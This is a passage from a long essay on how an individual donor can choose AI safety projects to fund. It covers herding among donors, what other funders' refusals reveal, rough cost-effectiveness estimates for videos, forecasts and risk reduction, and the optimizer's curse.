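2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on the most advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

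The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The first prediction could easily come true. If everyone else gave $1.5 billion a year (an invented figure), Anthropic money would make up 40% of the total at $1 billion a year. That is about 1.3% of the roughly $76 billion that the reported employee pledges and matching shares would be worth at $95 a share. Reaching 40% would show only that the money was concentrated, not that the donors agreed with each other.

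The second prediction is a better test, but it can't separate herding from other causes. Employees might avoid campaigners because they copy their colleagues, because they want to protect their shares, or because each has separately concluded that the campaigns won't work. The writer admits that METR's budget could also change for unrelated reasons.

The writer names several things that could prevent the problem. Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union are paying for more AI safety work. Foundations outside effective altruism, including Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund it. Funders may also have rules on conflicts of interest that the writer doesn't know about. Anthropic employs thousands of people with varied opinions, some of whom may support its critics.

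A commenter pointed out that Anthropic tends to attract people who already believe in its approach, so their views start converging earlier than the essay suggests. The hypothetical donor can act on this without knowing which explanation is right. If five Anthropic employees recommend the same evaluator, the donor should look for a sixth opinion from someone who works elsewhere, especially if the question is whether Anthropic needs stricter rules.

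### When following others makes sense

A donor who knows little should usually follow someone who knows more. Suppose a fund judges labs correctly 80% of the time, and the donor, after an afternoon's reading, is right 55% of the time. If the fund likes a lab and the donor doesn't, the lab still has a 77% chance of being good. Agreement that comes from copying can also be correct, as it is in three quarters of the herds in the main example. And if donors resemble Weizsäcker's participants, many of them stick to their own judgment when they should follow others.

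A gift copied from another donor can mislead later donors into counting it as an independent opinion. Someone who gives to METR because a fund did can prevent this by saying so.

### Tests for the donor

The donor should write down a judgement of each candidate before reading anyone else's. Two sentences and a rough probability are enough. Otherwise, a donor who ends up agreeing with Mowshowitz can't tell whether they agreed independently or he persuaded them. The donor can change the probability later but should note which fact led to the change. If the only new fact is that somebody famous gave, the donor should count the change as deference.

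The donor should trace each endorsement to its original source. A newcomer might count three supporters of Palisade Research: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Dickens, and a reader of Dickens's posts who donated to it. But in judging whether Palisade needed more money, Dickens relied on the fund, and the reader may have relied on Dickens.

Funders that reached their decisions separately may still have examined different things. The donor can ask each one what it checked itself, when it learned about the other grants, and whether it would have paid if nobody else had. For the four funders of the invented testing lab, the answers might look like this:

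| Funder | What it examined | What its grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ran the lab's tests and spoke to two former staff | A full opinion of the research |
| Second | Read the first funder's report | Almost nothing |
| Third | Checked the accounts | Evidence that the lab needs money |
| Fourth | Read the lab's papers before hearing of the other grants | A second opinion of the research |

The donor has two independent opinions of the research and one of the finances. The same questions apply when funders have turned a project down, since one funder's refusal can also lead others to refuse.

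Finally, the donor should publish reasons along with the choice. In the model, a wrong herd lasts because people see only what others did. If they could also see each person's signal, enough unfavourable ones would change their minds. Even a little public evidence helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of herds end up correct with no public information, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and 98% with ten.

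A comment on the project's Manifund page would be enough, such as "I gave $20,000. I read both papers and thought the second one was weak. I didn't check the budget, and relied on the first funder for that."

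## Interpreting the fact that other funders declined

Maya, the hypothetical researcher who wants $20,000 to build a test for deceptive AI models, is still looking for money. Perhaps no large funder has seen her proposal, or perhaps one read it closely and turned it down. A donor who finds her on a public platform usually can't tell which.

The difference matters because of adverse selection: a donor browsing unfunded projects sees only what better-informed funders left behind.

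A second problem is the winner's curse: whoever values something most highly tends to have overestimated it. Suppose five donors estimate how much good a project does, on an arbitrary scale. The true value is 10, and their estimates are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Each donor funds any project they rate above 13. The estimates are right on average, but only the donor who estimated 14 gives, and that estimate is 4 too high. This can happen even if the project has no hidden fault and all five donors were careful.

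Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, counts this among the most important things for a new grantmaker to understand. If other funders could have paid for a project, a donor's gift makes a difference only when all of them chose not to, and some of them may have known something the donor doesn't. The donor's overestimate of the project also grows as their judgement gets less reliable, which is a concern for someone with two and a half hours per candidate. Stein-Perlman's main remedy is to ask the other grantmakers for their reasons, although some may be secret or take too long to explain. Stein-Perlman admits that many of the post's points come from reasoning rather than experience, but a commenter with two and a half years in grantmaking thought it described how many AI safety grantmakers think.

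### How much a refusal should count

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, 20 are worth funding. A large funder reads them all and accepts 80% of the good ones (16) and 10% of the rest (8). It declines 4 good proposals and 72 others, so a declined proposal has about a 5% chance of being good (4 out of 76).

But the funder may not have read the proposal. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that it read any given one. Out of 1,000 proposals, it reads 300 and refuses 228, of which 12 are good. It never sees the other 700, of which 140 are good. That leaves 928 unfunded projects, of which 152, or about 16%, are good.

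| What the donor knows | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other funders | 20% |
| It is unfunded, with a 30% chance that the funder read it | 16% |
| It is unfunded, with a 90% chance that the funder read it | 7% |
| The funder refused it | 5% |
| Two equally accurate funders refused it independently | 1% |
| A less accurate funder refused it (one that accepts 50% of good projects and 20% of others) | 14% |

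The donor therefore needs a rough idea of whether other funders assessed the project. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) thought there was a fairly high chance that existing funders had already assessed an unfunded project if a donor had heard of it through the usual effective altruism channels, and a lower chance if the donor knew about it only through private contacts. Not every funder invites proposals. According to Manifund's bulletin this summer, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic had no open applications, and Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research.

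### What the Long-Term Future Fund saw

Linch, a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, described projects that had looked promising until a grantmaker investigated. Most of the cases came from that fund, and other funders or private donors later paid for many of them.

| What the fund received | What it found |
|---|---|
| An academic's proposal for a new line of safety research | A respected scientist in a neighbouring field said the approach was already common |
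| A proposal full of buzzwords, with endorsements from community members | The managers couldn't tell how it differed from work that makes AI more capable |
| A plan to reassess AI safety from a discipline rarely seen in the field | An acquaintance in that general field thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour |
| A promising plan from someone who seemed smart | An earlier grant had produced no results and no explanation |
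| A promising plan from another past grantee | The results of the earlier grant were mediocre |
| A project in a sensitive field | Another grantmaker reported serious doubts about the leader's professional competence |
| A promising plan from someone who was the subject of rumours | An investigation raised serious concerns about the applicant's character or integrity |

A careful donor could have discovered some of this by asking a specialist whether an idea was new, or asking an applicant to show what an earlier grant had produced. In the last two cases, the donor would have needed to know the right people or carry out an investigation.

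Linch also described several donors who gave quickly because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would fund the same projects, only more slowly. The fund had already rejected some of those projects. In another case, Linch had minor worries about an applicant and then learned that a different grantmaker had funded the applicant without, as far as Linch could tell, making the same checks. Linch later became fairly sure that none of the worries had come true.

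These cases show that hidden reasons exist and what they look like, but not how common they are. Linch chose cases that were interesting or involved a risk of harm, changed some details and merged some cases. The fund usually refused applications because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost. Readers can't check whether the fund judged these people fairly. One commenter called the first three refusals subjective judgements that other funders should make for themselves. Linch disagreed about the first, and saw it as a question of character because the applicant had presented common work as new.

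Niki Kotsenko, another commenter, asked what share of refusals were due to a bad applicant, a bad proposal, a poor fit with the funder or a lack of money, but nobody in the discussion had an answer. A refusal would be a very strong warning if all refusals were due to bad applicants, and no warning at all if they were all due to a lack of money.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* suggests that a funder may also decline a project for lack of money. It gives nine fictionalised examples of projects, costing from $6,000 to $175,000, that the fund narrowly accepted or refused. The examples mention no hidden faults, and the fund would have paid for more projects like them if it had had more money. One is a part-time attempt to replace pieces of a language model with readable programs, and another would pay a lawyer $25,000 to finish a book on governing AI. The hypothetical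 donor could pay for all of the first or most of the second.

### Why large funders turn down or miss good projects

Larks's warning against disagreeing with a large funder's refusal makes sense if the funder objected to the project's quality, but the funder could have declined for many other reasons.

Some projects are outside what a funder can or will support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024) gives the example of political campaigns, which foundations can't fund. It also mentions think tanks outside the United States that avoid American funders because they don't want to seem influenced by them.

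A funder may also decline a project because of concerns about reputation or limited attention. The areas that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that he generally believed these areas were valuable in expectation, but that each took some of his limited energy, and more when he lacked conviction. He first agreed with a commenter that reputation was part of the explanation, then withdrew the remark because he felt readers had misunderstood it. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to fund work on whether AI systems deserve moral concern, and to consider more right-leaning AI policy groups case by case. It may therefore be worthwhile for a project it refused in 2024 to apply again.

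Funders also often decline projects because they are short of staff. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Todd says a large funder can easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations that need less than $250,000. He suggests that small donors find such projects and then bring them to Coefficient Giving to expand.

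This May, the writer Scott Alexander challenged Coefficient Giving on this point. He named five organisations, including METR and Palisade, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they weren't fully funded if the main shortage was of grantmakers. Muehlhauser (2026), who wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* and works at Coefficient Giving, declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons why one that performs well may still need money:

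- It wants a wider range of funders.
- Its extra work would do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving requires.
- Its needs grew after its last grant, and staff can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting for a review.

Only the second reason is a judgement about what more money would achieve, and even that doesn't mean the funder found fault with the applicant. But Muehlhauser also wrote that specific information made him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and an outsider can't tell which ones. Larks replied that it would be very useful if Coefficient Giving told the fund which reason applied to which applicant.

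Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the opportunities the organisation recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants it makes with Good Ventures' money. This seems to contradict adverse selection. Coefficient Giving also admits to blind spots, such as being slow to recognise that technical safety research had become more valuable. It was trying to attract donors when it published the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it applies to projects that Coefficient Giving's staff had examined and liked but that needed money from someone else, so a donor can't assume the same of an unfunded project found on a website.

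To add these limits to the worked example, suppose the funder reads all 100 proposals but can't pay for half of them, whatever their quality. It refuses those 50, of which 10 are good. It also refuses 38 of the other 50, of which 2 are good. A refused project now has a 14% chance of being good (12 out of 88). If the donor learns why the funder refused it, the chance becomes 20% for a project the funder couldn't pay for, or 5% for one it could have. A donor who knows the reason can largely avoid adverse selection, because they no longer have to guess what the funder knew.

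*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a more direct way to avoid it. The writer, a Manifund regrantor, looked for projects that were too small, too political or too little known for other funders, and spent about $51,000 on eight of them. Three of the recipients hadn't asked for money until the regrantor suggested it, so other funders hadn't already turned them down. Coefficient Giving had more or less passed on two of the others. Most of the eight later received significant money from other funders. This is encouraging evidence that those funders liked the projects, but it doesn't show that the projects succeeded.

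### Early funding as seed investment

Austin Chen replied to Linch that avoiding bad grants may be the wrong aim. A university needs a high average because weak students damage the experience of the others. An investor in very young companies needs to avoid missing the next Facebook, and can accept 99 failures to find it. Chen thought funding longtermist projects was more like investing in young companies.

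Jeff Kaufman objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do harm. For instance, a donor might fund someone whose combative campaigning turns people against AI safety, or who publishes dangerous information. Chen agreed that this was possible but thought it depended on the numbers, and gave two invented sets of 100 projects:

| | Big successes | Harmful projects | No effect | Total |
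|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 at +1,000 | 4 at −100 | 95 | +600 |
| Second set | 2 at +1,000 | 3 at −1,000 | 95 | −1,000 |

Funding everything works well in the first set and badly in the second, where careful checks help a lot. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unimpressive at first. His example was his own company, the prediction site Manifold, which the start-up programme Y Combinator had rejected. He runs a platform for early projects, so he has a stake in this view, and nobody has data on which set is closer to reality.

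The argument does change how a refusal should affect the decision. In the first worked example, 1 in 19 refused projects is good. If the other 18 do nothing, backing a refused project is still the better choice when a good one would do more than 19 times as much good as the same money given to a fund. If one of the 18 instead does as much harm as the good one does good, the expected gain disappears. So the seed-investment argument is stronger for Maya's test, which at worst probably wastes $20,000, than for a protest group or research on dangerous viruses.

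Linch's character cases also don't fit the comparison with investors very well. A higher tolerance for failure can be a reason to fund an unproven founder with a strange idea, but not someone who has faked data.

### Finding out why

Professional funders don't always check with each other before making a grant. Chen said that Manifund had done so for only 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly to avoid bothering other funders. He thought checking was worthwhile only for grants above about $50,000, because it delays smaller ones. The hypothetical donor isn't in a hurry and has time to send two emails.

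The donor should ask Maya where she applied, when, for how much and what each funder told her. They should also ask which obvious funders she didn't try, and why, and whether the plan has changed since. It isn't suspicious if she can't explain a refusal. Linch said the Long-Term Future Fund mostly didn't give applicants that much detail, and recalled writing elaborate feedback for one person and then being talked out of sending it. It would be a worse sign if she refused to name the funders at all.

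With Maya's permission, the donor can ask each funder whether it declined because of something it found or because of its own limits. A funder can answer that without revealing anything confidential. Linch was willing to tell other grantmakers about concerns over an applicant's character, or an expert's view that the work wasn't new, but not that a proposal had simply scored too low. An individual donor may hear less. Linch's colleague Caleb Parikh said that data protection made it difficult to share information about most applications. If a funder never comments on applicants, the donor can't infer anything from its silence.

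**Sort the answer.** The chances below continue the invented example, before the donor has checked anything else.

| Reason | Chance that the project is good | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The funder never saw it | 20% | Evaluate it from scratch, and suggest that the project apply |
| The funder couldn't fund it | 20% | Check that the same limit doesn't apply to the donor |
| The funder disagreed on strategy | Between 5% and 20%, or higher | Decide who is right about the strategy |
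| The funder found a fault | 5% or less | Find out what it was and whether it still exists |

A refusal based on strategic disagreement is the hardest to interpret. If a funder turned down a protest group because it thinks protests backfire, a donor who has studied the evidence and disagrees can mostly ignore the refusal, but a donor with no opinion on protests should count it almost as heavily as a fault in the group.

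An applicant can fix some faults, for example by rewriting a vague plan or hiring someone with the missing skill, and a refusal of last year's version is then weak evidence about this year's. But credible evidence of dishonesty should be enough for the donor to decline. Some commenters on Linch's post worried that funders would pass on criticism that the applicant never hears, so the donor should give Maya a chance to respond if the funder allows it.

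Other funders' refusal shouldn't be a reason to give, either. Stein-Perlman considers it uncooperative to fund only what nobody else will, and also advises against rewarding people who hold back a request until it is urgent, because a rushed donor has no time to make these enquiries.

Suppose Maya applied to two funders. The first closed its programme before reading her proposal, so the donor learns nothing about its quality from that rejection. The second refused without giving a reason. The donor guesses that this funder lacks the money for half the proposals it receives, and so estimates a 14% chance that her project is good. One favourable, independent reference of the kind described earlier doubles the odds, raising the chance to 24%. If the second funder then replies that it doesn't support individuals, the chance rises to 33%. If it instead replies that it found a problem with her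 earlier work, the chance falls to 10%, and the donor should ask what the problem was before spending more time on the project.

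## Making a rough estimate of what a donation achieves

A donor who settles on a 33% chance that Maya's project is good still doesn't know what $20,000 would achieve there, or whether it would achieve more elsewhere. GiveWell can estimate this for malaria medicine because it has data from trials. An AI safety donor has to use rougher methods. They can count what a project produces per dollar, forecast whether it will reach a visible result with and without the gift, or guess directly how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. People have published attempts at all three.

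### Minutes of video per dollar

Videos are an easy place to start because anyone can look up how many people watched them. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels with this formula:

weighted minutes per dollar = views × length × share watched × audience × clarity × message ÷ cost

The last three factors before the cost are judgement calls:

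- **Audience** is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- **Clarity** also covers how important the message is. It is 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. If a donor would trade four minutes of another channel for one minute of Miles, that channel gets 0.25.
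- **Message** runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches what the donor wants people to hear.

Costs include unpaid work at a market rate, minus any income from adverts and sponsors. For Miles, the calculation went like this:

1. Views times length, assuming people watch 33% of a video, gives 31.6 million minutes.
2. Ten years at a guessed $100,000 a year cost $1 million, so each dollar bought about 32 minutes.
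3. His combined weight was 12, which makes about 379 weighted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen put good channels at roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes of viewing per dollar. They calculated that a dollar would buy 8 minutes through YouTube adverts, or 10 minutes by paying people the average global wage to watch, but those two figures are unweighted. Without his weight of 12, Miles gets four times as many minutes per dollar as the adverts. The rest of his lead comes from the weight, which reflects an opinion about his audience.

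Miles then gave better data in the comments. He had received only about $300,000 in grants, and people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. The study had also left out his videos for Computerphile, a computing channel, which added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. He thought the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, which would put him at about 4,700 to 5,600. That is probably too generous, because the $300,000 doesn't include his unpaid years or Computerphile's own costs. On the other hand, a grantmaker pointed out that some of the grants had paid for other projects. Estimates for this channel, the best known in the field, still differ by more than a factor of ten.

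### How the ranking moves

Michael Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and then by the geometric mean of views and minutes, relative to the average channel. Neither ranking uses the quality weights.

| Channel | Cost in the study | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 | 0.85 |
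| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000 | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $250,000 after income | 23 | 1.02 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 | 0.16 |

Trazzi leads by far on views but ranks fifth on the combined score. Miles ranks near the bottom on both, although his weight of 12 puts him near the top in the original study. Rational Animations ranks low in every version because it has spent so much.

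Trazzi, who interviewed people about a GiveWell for AI safety, objected to the data and the weights. The Future of Life Institute's 17 million views were for its whole channel, and the podcast had only about 1 million. If the $500,000 paid only for the podcast, the estimate should have been about 2 views per dollar, not 35. Abramovitch agreed that this entry had a wide margin of error.

The study had also understated the minutes people spent on Trazzi's own TikTok clips by a factor of about ten, and it charged Trazzi for 12 weeks of work when a grant had covered four. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but not to the cost. He argued that creators could otherwise look cheap by going unpaid for a while, and he raised the figure to $26,000 for 13 weeks. Here is what each version does to the result:

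| Data | Minutes per dollar | With Abramovitch's weight of 0.1 | With Trazzi's weight of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Corrected minutes, $26,000 cost | 160 | 16 | 160 |
| Corrected minutes, $8,000 cost | 389 | 39 | 389 |

So the clips are either nearly worthless or worth slightly more than Miles's original score. Neel Nanda thought 0.1 might be fair for TikTok but 0.2 was unreasonable for Trazzi's long YouTube interviews. Trazzi's first estimate also gave the clips 0.9 for clarity, but Trazzi halved it after Nanda objected.

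The weight of 12 for Miles is also based on anecdotal evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at a weekly social event or at Mox, a San Francisco venue popular with people in AI safety. Their answers are good evidence that Miles recruits people like them, but they don't show much about his other viewers.

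Nobody in this argument was neutral. Trazzi and Miles were defending their own work. Chen's platform, Manifund, funds AI safety videos, and Abramovitch had already used Trazzi's grant there as an example of wasteful spending, though he said he had planned the study before that. But Chen and Abramovitch published the spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights, so anyone can see how much the weights matter.

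### What a minute is worth

A minute of watching is useful only if it has some further effect. One commenter compared counting minutes to counting bed nets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. The formula gives the hour a higher score, 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure which he preferred, but replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video.

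If a video is meant to prompt action, it makes more sense to count actions than minutes watched. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, gives the example of Siliconversations, a small channel missing from the study. One of its videos was made only to get viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A polished Rational Animations video that promoted the same email tool had 1.4 million views and, as far as Trazzi could learn, produced far fewer emails. Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with successful actions per view, but admitted that this would miss a viewer who changes career three years later.

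80,000 Hours, which makes AI in Context, guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Its second long video cost $0.39 per hour watched, so video worth one hour of reading cost between $1.17 and $117. 80,000 Hours considers even $117 reasonable compared with its other programmes, but it has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything afterwards.

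An average can also be a bad guide to what an additional donation will achieve. Mox advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers with the claim that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of attention. That figure describes existing channels, so it leaves out most of the people who tried and gave up. New creators will probably do worse on average, even if one of them does as well as Miles.

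Research could produce better weights. A student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test what viewers understood at eight watch parties of ten people each, and to have trained raters and experts check the videos. Until somebody does this, the method works best for comparing two similar projects. A donor choosing between two YouTube channels can ask both for their watch time and full costs, and can leave out the audience weight if the audiences are alike. The donor can't use the method to compare either channel with Maya's test.

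### Forecasts with and without the gift

Forecasts can cover more kinds of work, as long as each project has a result that outsiders could recognise. In August 2026, an employee of FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July. Each forecast was roughly about whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would do something public that takes substantial resources and relies on the project's new work. For Transluce, for example, this would mean two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documenting its tools in official evaluations.

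The tool estimated the chance of this with no funding, with part of the request and with all of it. A donor needs the difference between these chances, and can't get it by comparing projects that found money with projects that didn't, because donors choose the proposals they think most promising. Suppose a careful donor looks back at 100 proposals. Of the 20 they funded, 12 succeeded (60%), as did 16 of the 80 they turned down (20%). Perhaps 10 of the 20 funded projects would have succeeded anyway with money from someone else. In that case, the donor's money caused two extra successes and raised the funded projects' success rate by 10 percentage points, much less than the 40-point gap between the two groups.

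FutureSearch's forecast for a gift of nothing therefore allows for other donors stepping in. These are seven of the 18 results:

| Project | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% | 19 | 1.7 |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
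| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

ControlAI has the largest total gain of all 18. AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, has by far the largest gain per dollar. It gains 10 points for $50,000, more than six times ControlAI's rate.

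FutureSearch tested a partial sum of $20,000 for AI Safety Camp, the same amount our hypothetical donor has. That donation raises the chance from 16% to 20%, a gain of 4 percentage points. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, so a proportional share for $20,000 would be 1.2 points.

Neither ranking measures impact, because the outcomes aren't equally valuable. AI Safety Camp succeeds if recognised AI safety organisations or researchers adopt two pieces of its work. ControlAI succeeds if it has 250 members of parliament from G7 countries other than the United States supporting its campaign statements. A donor who thinks ControlAI's outcome is worth more than about 3.3 times the camp's should prefer ControlAI. A donor who thinks its campaign is harmful should count the gain as a loss.

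The choice of target also affects the numbers. The Tarbell Center gains only 3 points partly because it was already likely to reach its target of two official citations of journalism it supports. With a target of 20 citations, the same money might have looked much more useful. A target also doesn't measure how far a result falls short of it or exceeds it, so with a target of 250 parliamentarians, 249 count as failure and 500 count no more than 250.

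The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and didn't contact the applicants. FutureSearch warns that it spends little effort on red flags that barely change the chance of success, so a founder's dishonesty could go unnoticed. It also left out projects that didn't suit the question, such as the debate channel Doom Debates. The author disclosed working for the company, and the free results also advertise its product.

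These forecasts will be hard to check even in 2029. We will know by then whether ControlAI reached 250 names with the money it received, but not whether it would have done so with a different amount. A gain of 3 points is also small enough to be noise in the tool's estimates. The forecasts can still help donors question their own numbers. For example, a donor who expected $20,000 to greatly improve ControlAI's chances would need to explain why the tool is wrong.

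### Guessing the reduction in risk

The most ambitious approach is to estimate how much a gift reduces the probability of catastrophe. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out how feasible this was. He listed the questions someone would have to answer about each organisation, such as whether the UK parliamentary group for future generations had any proposals ready for ministers, and gave tentative answers. He did not produce a figure for each organisation's total impact.

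Sempere came closest with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after something like a nuclear war. ALLFED's model gave a 95% chance that an extra dollar for its field did more good than one for AI safety. Sempere kept the model's structure, put in his own numbers and got 50%. He thought 50% was still a good result for ALLFED, but it made him distrust the 95%.

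For LessWrong, he treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time. At that rate, the 40,000 votes in 2020 were equal to about 17 years of research, and LessWrong had a staff of around six. He pointed out that many of the posts might have appeared elsewhere anyway. Comparing forecasts with and without the gift is meant to address this problem.

Sempere, who is unusually open about his errors, counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in an earlier review of 24 grants. In another review, he found significant errors in at least three of the ten evaluations. A donor who makes an estimate in one evening should expect to make more errors than he did.

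He did produce a direct estimate later, for the charity evaluator SoGive, and published it this July. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, treats the whole AI safety field as a single project with these inputs:

- It has reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
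- They have worked for three to seven years on average.

Employing 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years costs $1 billion. If they reduced the risk by half a percentage point, each hundredth of a point cost $20 million. Sempere's full calculation gives a median of $26.7 million and a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. SoGive thought the field might have reduced risk by more than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, though at a higher cost per person.

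He also worked out two cost limits for deciding what to fund. Work that reduces the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point for about $5.4 million or less deserves enthusiastic funding, and work that needs more than about $3 billion to do the same should be dropped. The lower limit is what the field could afford to pay for each hundredth of a point if it spent all its money and removed all the risk. His range for AI safety research starts below the lower limit and ends between the two, so the research shouldn't be dropped, but the range doesn't show that it deserves enthusiastic funding.

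### Microdooms

In microdooms (millionths of the probability of catastrophe), a hundredth of a percentage point is 100. The unit lets people compare projects without agreeing on how many people might live in the future. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used it to estimate the value of one more person working on AI safety, starting from a field of 350:

- If growth from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points in a straight line, each career averts about 10 microdooms.
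- If a field of 100,000 would cut it by 20 points, with diminishing returns, one more career averts 49.
- If the existing 350 have already cut it by 10 points, the average career averts 286. But the writer assumed that 10% of people do 90% of the good, so the median is only 31.

In the middle case, a field ten times as large would reduce the value of another career from 49 to about 5.

The person in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* who guessed 400 microdooms for an AI law also made an estimate for one person-year of research. They assumed that 3,000 person-years had solved 1% of the problem of making AI safe, and that a full solution was half of what humanity needs. Taken at face value, these assumptions give 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms per person-year.

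To compare these estimates, suppose that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a career lasts ten years:

| Estimate | Microdooms averted by $20,000 |
|---|---|
| Sempere, most pessimistic end | 0.0016 |
| Sempere, median | 0.07 |
| Straight-line growth | 0.2 |
| Share of research progress | 0.3 |
| Diminishing returns | 1.0 |
| Existing field, average | 5.7 |

The largest estimate is more than 3,000 times the smallest. But with 8 billion people alive, even the smallest, 0.0016 microdooms, is equivalent to saving about 13 lives, while GiveWell's top charities would save four to seven with the same money. The forum writer concluded that AI safety is probably much more effective than GiveWell's charities at saving people alive today.

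That conclusion depends on the first input, because every row takes an assumed reduction in risk from the whole field and divides it by people or money. Someone who believes the field has achieved nothing gets an estimate of zero, and Sempere wasn't sure that the field's effect was positive. It may have drawn attention to how powerful AI could become and so encouraged companies to build it. Commenters on the microdooms post added that most research has little lasting influence, and that some of it would have happened later anyway. Two people who agree on how much a project cuts this decade's risk can also disagree a hundredfold on microdooms if one expects the danger to last a hundred times longer.

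A more practical problem for the invented donor is that these figures are averages across a field, so they give the same estimate for Maya's test as for any other research project that costs $20,000. They might help someone choose between AI safety and malaria, but they can't help the donor choose from a shortlist of four. In his own table of methods, Sempere rates direct estimates as "maybe" and recommends estimating intermediate outputs instead.

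### The optimizer's curse

Whichever method the donor uses, the project with the highest estimate will probably achieve less than estimated. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse among funders, but it affects a single donor who compares many projects. Suppose ten projects each have a true value of 1, and the donor's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 2. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 4.1, but the project the donor picks because of it will still have a true value of 1.

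AI in Context may be a real example. When Abramovitch and Chen ranked it, the channel had one proper video, which had done far better than its makers expected. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned in the comments to expect the next one to do worse. The next video still got 2.7 million views, but an hour of watching cost $0.39 instead of $0.11. Dickens had suggested trusting a channel's average more when it had made many videos, as Miles had.

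The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards what the donor would expect from a typical project. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves:

corrected value = typical value + weight × (estimate − typical value)

weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of true values among projects of this kind. Suppose the typical value is 1 and the spread is also 1:

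| | Estimate | Error | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting project | 5 | 2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 |
| Solid project | 3 | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 |

The order reverses, and the donor should choose the project with the lower estimate.

Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2011, while running GiveWell. He thought that people who multiply rough guesses together rarely lower their answers nearly enough, even when they believe they are being conservative. In his experience, the more GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 13 lives, and even more so the roughly 45,000 that the table's last row implies.

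But the correction also depends on guesses. If the spread among projects is 2 instead of 1, the exciting project's estimate becomes 3.0 and the solid one's 2.6, which reverses the order again. So a donor who agrees with Austin Chen that the best projects are vastly better than the rest should shrink estimates less. A donor who thinks most projects on their shortlist are about equally good should mostly ignore the estimates and look at costs and funding gaps.

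### A template for $20,000

The donor can fill in a simple version for each finalist in under an hour. All the numbers here are invented.

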